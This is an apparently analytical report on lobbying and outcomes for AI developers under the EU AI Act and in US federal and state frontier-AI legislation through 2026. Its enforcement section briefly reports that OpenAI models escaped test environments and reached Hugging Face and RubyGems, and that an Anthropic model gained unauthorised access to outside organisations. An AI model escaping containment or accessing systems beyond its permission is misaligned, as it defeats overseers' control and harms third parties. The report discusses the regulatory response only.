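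These figures are judgements and could change. The Commission must adopt the delegated acts that limit overlapping duties for Section A products by 2 August 2027. If those acts give device makers substantial relief, governments could argue that the transfer is no longer necessary, and the estimate should fall to perhaps 45%. If the Commission is late or grants little relief, the estimate should rise. A serious accident involving medical AI would lower it further by bringing the provision publicity it has so far avoided. An intervention by Merz on behalf of device makers would raise it to about 75%.

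If the transfer passes without such an intervention, the government account will be weaker. It would still explain why machinery won in a contested negotiation with a few weeks to spare, but a sector with a sympathetic Commission department could win the same exemption in a health bill. Nine of the twelve original laws would remain in Section A, and their manufacturers could cite two precedents when their own product laws are next revised.

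## How general-purpose model developers fared in the EU, 2021 to 2026

Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and the French company Mistral, won lighter duties and one short delay, and open-source developers won a partial exemption. Every attempt to remove or postpone the duties themselves failed. On the sector-law account, these developers should have won nothing, because they had no safety law of their own to point to, unlike the machine makers who wanted to leave Section A.

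### A gap in the 2021 proposal

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI by intended purpose. Software sold for ranking job applicants was high-risk, but a model that could rank applicants, write poems and summarise contracts had no single purpose, so it matched no entry on the list of high-risk uses. Developers of such models had not won an exemption, because there was no duty that could have applied to them. Few officials were thinking about these models at the time, 19 months before ChatGPT was released.

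Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, proposed making the gap explicit by stating that selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring the seller under the Act. France took over the chair in January 2022 and moved to cover these systems. The position ministers adopted that December applied high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes, with the Commission to work out the details later. A developer could avoid the duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

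The Slovenian draft is the closest that model developers have come to a full exemption. It was abandoned months before ChatGPT's release, so public attention cannot explain its failure. A more likely reason is that a small company building a high-risk product on someone else's model needs information from others about that model to document its product.

Companies, campaign groups, researchers and other non-state actors all expressed some concern about AI and supported some form of regulation in their responses to the Commission's public consultations on AI, according to *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024). Businesses worried less than the others and preferred laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with commercially competitive AI sectors, where companies have more to lose from strict rules.

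The study measures what respondents wanted, not whether they got it. The consultations predate ChatGPT, so they show attitudes to AI in general, and a respondent who accepted rules for exam-scoring software might have opposed rules for general-purpose models. Still, the result on competitive sectors fits what happened later, when the governments that pressed hardest for lighter model duties were those with national developers to protect.

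### OpenAI's lobbying and Parliament's text of June 2023

In September 2022, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, which *Time* published the following June. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments. Accepting these arguments would have left most of the burden with the companies that put models to use.

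Parliament accepted part of this. Its position of 14 June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, but it created separate duties for "foundation models", meaning large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to assess and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, involve independent experts in testing, run a quality management system and register each model in an EU database. Developers of open-source models would have had the same duties.

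Whether OpenAI succeeded depends on which earlier draft is the baseline. It escaped the high-risk label compared with the Council's text of December 2022, but compared with the 2021 proposal, it went from no duties to a long list of them.

By May 2023 ChatGPT had made general-purpose models famous, and company pressure seemed to achieve little. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply, then took the remark back within days. Two weeks after Parliament's vote, more than 150 executives, including those of Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in a letter that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. Culpepper's theory fits this period well, because the companies had plenty of money and expertise but were lobbying on the one AI topic that voters were following.

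### The French, German and Italian paper

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the three largest member states, turned against Parliament's approach. After a meeting on 10 November broke up over the issue, they circulated a joint paper arguing that the Act should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying technology to codes of conduct. The table compares their request with Parliament's text and the final law.

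| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for all such models | Risk assessment, independent testing, quality management, registration | A published "model card" describing the model, and a code of conduct | Technical documentation, information for downstream companies, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
| Extra duties for the most capable models | None; one list for all | None | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
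| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The governments wanted the model cards to be mandatory, so their request would not have exempted developers completely. But without fines, a developer could have ignored its duties with little consequence, at least for the first years.

France chaired the Council in 2022 while the draft moved towards duties for general-purpose systems, but it later changed direction. Mistral was founded in April 2023, with Cédric O, a former French digital minister, as an adviser and shareholder. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) describes President Emmanuel Macron as lobbying overtly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral. Germany also had its own developer, Aleph Alpha.

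### Did small European firms cause the shift?

The most detailed account of this turn is a Peking University undergraduate thesis on how the EU came to its decisions about general-purpose AI. Its author, Wang Zijian (2025), combined process tracing with a test of how well rival explanations fitted each stage. The sources were legislative drafts, official statements, company position papers, lobbying records and press reports. Wang divided the negotiation into three periods:

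- From June to December 2022, legislators looked for a way to cover general-purpose AI and made limited compromises.
- From December 2022 to June 2023, lobbying by large multinationals peaked, and the text became stricter anyway.
- From June to December 2023, European firms such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha joined in, and legislators gave way.

Wang concludes that small and medium-sized European firms succeeded where American ones had failed because they had better access, more credible technical information and values closer to the EU's, especially its wish for technological independence. They gained this access through their own governments, which adopted the firms' positions as national ones.

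The order of events supports this. Legislators softened the text within months of the European firms' arrival, after large American companies had lobbied hard for a year without success. It also counts against the claim that money decides the outcome, since Google and Microsoft had far more money than Mistral.

The thesis is weaker on which of the firms' advantages mattered. It covers a single case, in which the companies with access, credibility and shared values also had a sponsoring government, so the effects are hard to separate. Being small is the least convincing explanation. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, whose members mostly build on other companies' models, wanted binding duties for developers, and most small firms had the same interest. If being small and European had been enough, the Alliance should have had as much influence as Mistral. Company documents and press reports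 also provide little evidence of what ministers would have done without lobbying, and a government that wants a national AI champion may not need much persuading.

Wang also overstates the retreat by describing the result as encouraging self-regulation for all but a few models. Developers of every general-purpose model on the EU market have at least the copyright and training-data duties, and the Commission can fine those that neglect them.

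### The two-tier deal of December 2023

Negotiators reached agreement on 9 December after three days of talks. They kept light duties for all general-purpose models and reserved the heavier ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

The law presumes that a model belongs in this upper tier if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Chun and colleagues report that this figure was a compromise between 10^24 and 10^26, with Parliament and the Commission on opposing sides. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, they reach the threshold in about 29 days. They would reach 10^24 in about three days and 10^26 in about 290 days. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the tier, and the Commission can add a smaller model by decision.

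Mistral's published models were then far below the threshold, while the largest American models were near or above it. The deal thus gave the sponsored firm most of what it needed without exempting its American rivals. Macron complained within days that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced, but France joined the other governments in approving the text in February 2024.

Developers won a lighter duty for most models, and government sponsorship is the best explanation. The sponsors' blocking power explains much of the concession. France, Germany and Italy needed only one more state to stop the Act, and Parliament, with elections due in June 2024, had more to lose if it failed. The three governments still had to accept binding duties and fines because the Council was divided and, by then, an AI Act without rules for ChatGPT would have been hard to explain to voters.

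### The open-source exception

Developers of open models won a partial exemption. A developer qualifies if it publishes its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training), its architecture and information on its use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. It then does not have to write the technical documentation for authorities or the information file for downstream companies. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not have to appoint a representative there.

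The exemption does not cover models in the upper tier. Chun and colleagues point out that other open models, like closed ones, must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The licence condition also excludes some well-known models. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, and under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 such restrictions are incompatible with open source.

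Like Mistral and Macron, the German non-profit LAION lobbied for open-source AI, and in July 2023 it published joint proposals with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others. Junk found that coalitions of different types of organisation do better on issues that draw many lobbyists, and this coalition fits the pattern. It could also argue that anyone can inspect a published model, so a confidential file for the authorities adds less. This resembles the manufacturers' argument about duplicate rules, except that here the information really is available elsewhere, at least in part. Weights do not reveal what data a developer used, which may be why the requirement to summarise training data stayed.

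### How the Code of Practice changed between drafts

The Act describes model developers' duties in a few paragraphs, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaign groups took part. Drafts appeared in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The final Code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and three weeks before the duties took effect.

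Several changes favoured developers:

- The December draft listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every developer of an upper-tier model had to assess. The March draft moved it to a list of optional ones.
- The drafters removed most of the numerical performance indicators by which the AI Office could have measured compliance.
- Publishing a summary of the copyright policy became something the Code encourages.
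- Sixteen safety commitments in the March draft became ten in the final text, partly through merging.

Developers had publicly asked for changes of this kind. In February 2025, Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, objected to demands on copyright and outside testing that in his view went beyond the Act, and Meta called the draft unworkable. The US government sent objections in April. Campaign groups complained that the drafters held separate workshops with model developers and gave others far fewer chances to speak.

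Opponents won some concessions. In March, members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested against making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights optional. The final Code requires developers to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. The Code also kept the outside evaluation requirement, although developers can skip it if their model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

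This is the case that the information account explains best, because the issues were technical, the developers held the knowledge, and the changes concerned definitions and methods. This does not prove that their comments caused the changes, since a drafter with no contact with Google might also have dropped indicators that nobody knew how to calculate. The Code is also still demanding in places. Gardhouse and colleagues find that it requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks, while the Act itself contains relatively little on malicious use of AI agents. Developers won a lighter text than the draft, but it may still be stricter than a minimal reading of the law would require.

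Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code. According to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*, Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Refusing to sign brought no exemption, because a developer outside the Code must meet the same legal duties and show its compliance in some other way.

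### The call for a pause, and the Omnibus

On 3 July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the AI Act that would cover both the duties for high-risk systems and those for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesperson answered the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period.

The Commission kept to that for models, and the duties began on 2 August 2025. The developers' only relief was a year without enforcement, which legislators had written into the original Act, and a deadline of August 2027 for models already on sale. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a delay for high-risk systems. Slaughter and May's *AI Act changes* notes that intense lobbying preceded the proposal.

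The same coalition asked for both delays in the same letter, so its size and wealth cannot explain why only one succeeded. Two differences can explain it. First, the standards for high-risk systems were unfinished, which gave officials a reason to wait, whereas the Code was ready a week after the letter. Second, the French and German governments jointly backed a delay of the high-risk rules at a Berlin summit in November, but did not ask for a delay of the model rules. Mistral's chief executive had signed the letter, but the company also signed the Code, so it had little left to gain from fighting the duties on models.

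The Omnibus did not change the core duties for models, but it gave developers slightly more time to start putting machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, sound, video and text. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* reported that Parliament's negotiating position gave providers until 2 November 2026. The final law gave systems already on the market until 2 December, four months after the original date. The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of systems whose provider made the underlying model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model now deals mainly with one authority, which saves it work but prevents it from benefiting from a lenient national regulator.

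### Why developers got softer duties but no exit

No product law could take over the duties, so exempting model developers would have been open deregulation, which few politicians were ready to defend once ChatGPT was famous. This explains why developers never won an exemption like the one for machinery, but not why they won any concessions.

Divisions within industry also help explain the outcome. Whenever a model developer loses a duty, the banks, hospital suppliers and software start-ups that build on its model know less about it but keep their own duties. In the machinery dispute, no other manufacturers lost when machine makers won. With AI models, though, many companies that wanted lighter rules for themselves had reason to want firm rules for their suppliers. The coalition for weaker model duties was therefore smaller than industry's overall size suggests.

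The developers' nationality also mattered. Most of the leading developers are American, and no member state would jeopardize a negotiation to help Google. France and Germany backed their own companies, which needed relief for smaller and open models but did not need the upper tier abolished. The relief that governments won therefore matched Mistral's interests.

The pressure to reopen the law fell once it was settled this way. The remaining heavy duties applied to a handful of rich companies, most of which had signed the Code. These companies could not campaign with the image of small firms struggling with paperwork, the most effective one in the lobbying on high-risk systems.

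### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and, as a last resort, have a model taken off the EU market. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

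The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August, when it sent developers requests for information. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and the new requests as a sign that the Office expects developers to have their documents ready. Developers of upper-tier models received additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, having found that some had not published the summary of their training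 data. A company that ignores the first request can receive another, backed by a fine.

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

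The Act's research exemption, which covers testing before release, may give the companies a defence, although it was not written for them. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. The Commission disagrees. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its main training run.

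The two readings conflict more over some models than others. If the escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, its developer had continuing duties to manage that model's risks, and a test does not obviously suspend them. If the developer releases the model later, the Commission can ask what happened during training. The exclusion is strongest for a model the developer only uses internally. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation built around placing products on the market, which leaves the Office's powers over unreleased models open to interpretation.

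The Commission has already acted on its broader reading in one case. In May 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had failed to submit a report required by the Act. OpenAI could only have owed that report if the duty to report incidents covers testing. If a court sided with the companies, frontier developers would gain an exemption for the stage at which their newest models are least understood, without having lobbied for it in 2026.

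So far the Commission has talked about stronger measures than it has taken. In September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. By early December, the only formal steps the Office was known to have taken against model developers were requests for information.

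Limited capacity at the European Commission's AI Office is one reason enforcement has been slow. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 people there work on AI safety, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites reporting that the Office is still building the technical knowledge it needs. Axel Voss, a conservative member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was not at the level he would like. A group this small, which depends on developers for test results and incident reports, can be slow even if no one has lobbied it. Slow enforcement also gives developers a kind of relief, but only as long as the Office stays small.

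American pressure is another possible reason, but the evidence for it is mixed. The Trump administration has criticised the EU's digital rules throughout, and von der Leyen reportedly held back a fine on Google to avoid retaliation. But months later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and it sent the AI Act requests to American companies in the same year.

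## How frontier developers fared in the United States

Most of the developers that the EU's AI Office questioned in August 2026 are American, and no federal statute imposes comparable duties on them at home. Congress has discussed one since 2023. California and New York have passed their own laws, and parts of the industry have asked Congress and the president to override them. The explanations tested so far come mainly from research on European lawmaking, and some work less well in a system with fifty state legislatures and a president.

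### Whose arguments dominated the Senate hearings

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) sorted about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies build it in keeping with American values.

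Some senators made bolder claims about AI's benefits than the industry did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that current systems could not yet help to cure cancer. At the second hearing, the chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses. IBM's witness asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and France, Germany and Italy argued for the same approach in Brussels six months later.

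Leach shows that industry and senators thought alike, but not that industry persuaded them. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and the Nvidia executive whom Leach quotes using the same image did not speak until the third. The count of witnesses is also uncertain. Leach reports 21 people in one place and "ten of sixteen" from industry in another, and the appendix labels the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as both academia and industry, although he had called for a pause in AI development and later supported California's strictest bill.

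Despite the shared ideas, Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced models in September 2023. OpenAI itself favoured licensing at the time. Congress passed neither that proposal nor any other law on frontier models. Industry's framing may have contributed, but Congress has also failed to pass many technology bills unrelated to AI.

### Three state bills

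California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with its sponsors. The table draws mainly on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier developers by the think tank CSIS.

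| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) | RAISE Act (enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of costly fine-tuned versions; operators of computing clusters; auditors | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with at least $500 million in yearly revenue | As in SB 53 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
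| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audit | Compulsory | Optional; developers disclose whether they used one | As in SB 53 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No |

SB 1047 changed considerably before it reached the governor. One early version contained an exemption in the strict sense, which let a developer escape most duties by determining that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed deleting that exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. Other changes favoured developers. In August, Wiener dropped a planned state office, the Frontier Model Division, which, according to the California Senate Judiciary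 Committee's analysis of an early draft, would have reviewed yearly certification reports. He also dropped criminal penalties for false statements and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent practices before any harm had occurred. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, attributes these changes to conversations with industry, academics and open-source developers.

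The later bills lost their most demanding parts too. CSIS reports that a duty to hire an outside evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final vote. RAISE lost the same duty, its whistleblower protections and a clause covering cheaper models trained on a stronger model's outputs. Legislators also made some provisions stricter. SB 53 counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, down from 100 in the earlier draft, and RAISE added loss of control over a model to the risks that developers must address.

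The thresholds may matter more than any of these cuts. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26, enough for the EU's upper tier but too little for California's or New York's threshold. If the estimates are right, the main duties in both states did not apply to most of the leading developers, including Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53. Developers seldom publish their training compute, so the true number of models above 10^26 could be higher.

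### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models and could create "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be equally dangerous. He still signed SB 53, even though it is narrower because it adds a revenue test. Wiener's draft had included a process for extending the law to smaller developers, through a report by the attorney general and a new statute, but legislators removed that process.

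The burden on companies is a better explanation. Michigan Public (2024) reports that Newsom thought the vetoed bill's requirements were strict enough to burden California's leading AI companies. The heaviest, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), would have let the attorney general hold developers liable for harm or imminent threats from models they controlled, and would have required developers to be able to turn those models off. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. New advice may also have changed Newsom's position. After the veto, he convened the working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. SB 53 shares the report's emphasis on transparency but omits the outside evaluations it recommended.

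The camps also changed between SB 1047 and SB 53. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had criticised SB 1047 and registered lobbyists to work on it. Google and Meta opposed it too. Safety groups, Bengio and Elon Musk, who owned an AI developer, supported it. Anthropic became more favourable to the bill after Wiener adopted several of its amendments, but did not fully endorse it. Anthropic did endorse SB 53, which trade associations continued to oppose.

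OpenAI asked Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. Manufacturers make the same argument against duplicate rules, but OpenAI made it for an industry without a safety law of its own. The request achieved little, because although SB 53 lets developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule if the state recognises one, they must still meet the law's other requirements.

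The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists a 37 to 0 Senate vote for SB 53, which can make support for the bill look broader than it was. Senators voted on a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing, before Wiener added the duty to publish safety plans in July 2025.

Information probably had its largest effect before anyone voted. In 2025 Anthropic published a model law on transparency for legislators to copy. It covered only the largest developers, most of which had already written their own safety frameworks. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described this method, in which a company publishes its own policy so that officials start from it. CSIS concludes that the most burdensome state proposals failed and that the ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Still, the two enacted laws go beyond Anthropic's proposal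 by requiring developers to protect their models from theft, and in 2026 Illinois legislators went further with a bill, SB 315, that makes outside audits compulsory.

### The attempts to displace state laws

Preemption would free developers from all these laws at once. A federal law that put nothing in their place would amount to a full exemption from state duties. If it added federal duties, it would resemble the machinery transfer, in which one set of rules replaces another.

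| Attempt | What it proposed or did | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1, on 1 July 2025 |
| Annual defence bill, late 2025 | Blocked state AI laws | Republicans dropped it |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Created a task force to sue states and threatened their federal funding | State laws stand unless a court or Congress displaces them |
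| White House recommendations, March 2026 | Asked Congress for a light national law that overrides state ones | Congress has not passed one |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year preemption | A discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Sets national rules for frontier developers | Introduced in the House, not enacted |

The moratorium had passed the House in May 2025. Its supporters needed only a simple majority in the Senate because it was part of a budget bill, and they had a Republican majority, a sympathetic president and the backing of large technology companies. They lost because much of the opposition came from Republicans. Forty state attorneys general of both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated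 a compromise, then abandoned it and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because once the compromise had failed, senators who had supported a moratorium had nothing to gain from voting to keep it.

President Trump pressed Congress again that autumn to block state AI laws. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes the Senate majority leader, John Thune, calling the measure "controversial" and reports him saying both sides were dug in. It also cites Forbes's estimate of a $150 million lobbying war, in which Americans for Responsible Innovation, funded partly by safety-focused donors, was a dominant group on the states' side. The opponents of preemption therefore had money, which opponents of business in Brussels often lack.

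The executive order followed within days. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order relied on lawsuits, conditions on federal money and agency reviews. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported in October 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal law and that the dispute over Colorado's AI law had reached the courts. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested every federal move since the order, and in late November it argued that no president or agency could erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

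The administration's position became more complicated in 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the White House then considered a government review before release, but settled in June on an order that lets companies volunteer access to their models. That month the administration also used export controls to block foreigners from accessing Mythos and a related model, Fable. No state law gives a governor comparable power over a released model. Developers who prefer federal regulation to California's mild, predictable duties may therefore end up with heavier and less predictable ones.

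The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it in that form because it displaced too much state law and gave federal authorities too little power. In July, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

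In 2025, supporters of preemption asked for ten years of relief with no federal rules in exchange. A year later, the leading proposal combined three years of relief with federal duties. European governments set a similar condition when they insisted on replacement rules for machinery.

### Election money in 2026

The split among developers became a contest between super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that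 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it went to elections.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies, executives and investors at more than $180 million, including money to groups that do not name their donors. According to Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million of industry money on 68 congressional seats. The table shows the New York primary and contests from Sataua's list of close races.

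| Race | Leading the Future's network | Public First's network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, together with a pro-data-centre committee | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | None listed | Flint lost |
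| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future's opposition to him looks like a warning to other legislators. He lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future's money may have kept Bores out of Congress without electing an opponent of AI laws.

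After that race the networks avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and attributes this to public anger over data centres and jobs. Graham's opponent in South Carolina made an issue of the networks' support, using the nickname "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent. Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

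Win rates are a poor measure of such campaigns. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied. Fairshake advertised 86 winners in 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones, and about half of its money backed losers.

The election results are also a poor measure of opinion on preemption. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) credits voter anger over data centres, not over safety rules, with helping the Democrats, who won control of Congress. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but someone who dislikes their noise and electricity use may have no view on who should audit a model.

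### How the European explanations perform

The entries below are judgements about whether each explanation would have predicted the outcome.

| Outcome | Camp size | Information | Public attention | Sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | Unclear; most large developers opposed a bill with broad support in the legislature | Partly; it shaped the amendments | No; a famous bill should have been hard to kill | Yes; Newsom |
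| SB 53 and RAISE pass in light form | Yes; developers were divided | Yes; the duties follow company practice | Partly; fewer people followed the details | Yes; both governors wanted a law with modest duties |
| Senate removes the 2025 moratorium | Yes, if state officials count as members of the camp | No; technical knowledge played little part | Yes; opposition grew with coverage | No; House leaders and the White House supported it |
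| Republicans drop the block from the defence bill | Unclear; both sides had money and allies | No | Yes | No; the president asked for it |

Government sponsorship explains the state results best and the federal results worst because the sponsors had different powers. Newsom could veto SB 1047 on his own, and Germany could assemble a blocking minority in the EU Council. Trump wanted Congress to pass legislation, which takes a majority in each chamber and usually 60 votes in the Senate. In both the US and the EU, sponsors have been more useful for blocking proposed duties than for removing those already in force, except in machinery.

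Camp size explains the federal outcome better than the one in Sacramento, but only if the theory is changed to count public officials as well as the interest groups Klüver counted. The most influential lobbyists in the fight over the moratorium were governors and attorneys general defending their own powers, and they would presumably have opposed a ban on state rules for any industry.

Public attention has had mixed effects. It did not save SB 1047, perhaps because few ordinary voters knew of the bill, though it was famous in Silicon Valley. The moratorium's defeat fits Culpepper's theory better, since the moratorium's supporters put it in a budget bill of several hundred pages and it failed once musicians, parents' groups and state officials noticed it. The networks' retreat to safe seats after June 2026 also fits the theory.

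### What European research cannot show here

Researchers on EU lobbying measure money by staff or lobbying budgets. Governments nominate commissioners, so no company can finance a commissioner's election or defeat. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United* allowed corporations to spend without limit on independent campaigning. The finding that a group's own wealth has little effect in Brussels therefore cannot be assumed to apply to American election spending, and neither can the results of the American study of 98 policy issues, which tested lobbying expenditure. Election money could work mainly by deterring legislators from writing bills, and no sample would include a bill that nobody introduced. The Campaign Legal Center argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. AI donors had not won preemption from Congress by December 2026, though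 their spending may have deterred legislators from writing other laws like RAISE.

Vetoes make success harder to measure. Suppose SB 1047 scores 8 and SB 53 scores 3 on an invented ten-point scale of strictness, where 0 means no law. A study that ended in December 2024 would record a complete victory for SB 1047's opponents, while one that ended a year later would record a move from 0 to 3 against them. EU laws can fail too, but no single official can cancel a text that both chambers have approved. Klüver's theory concerns how institutions weigh two camps, so it explains little about a decision by one governor with an industry to protect and a political future to consider.

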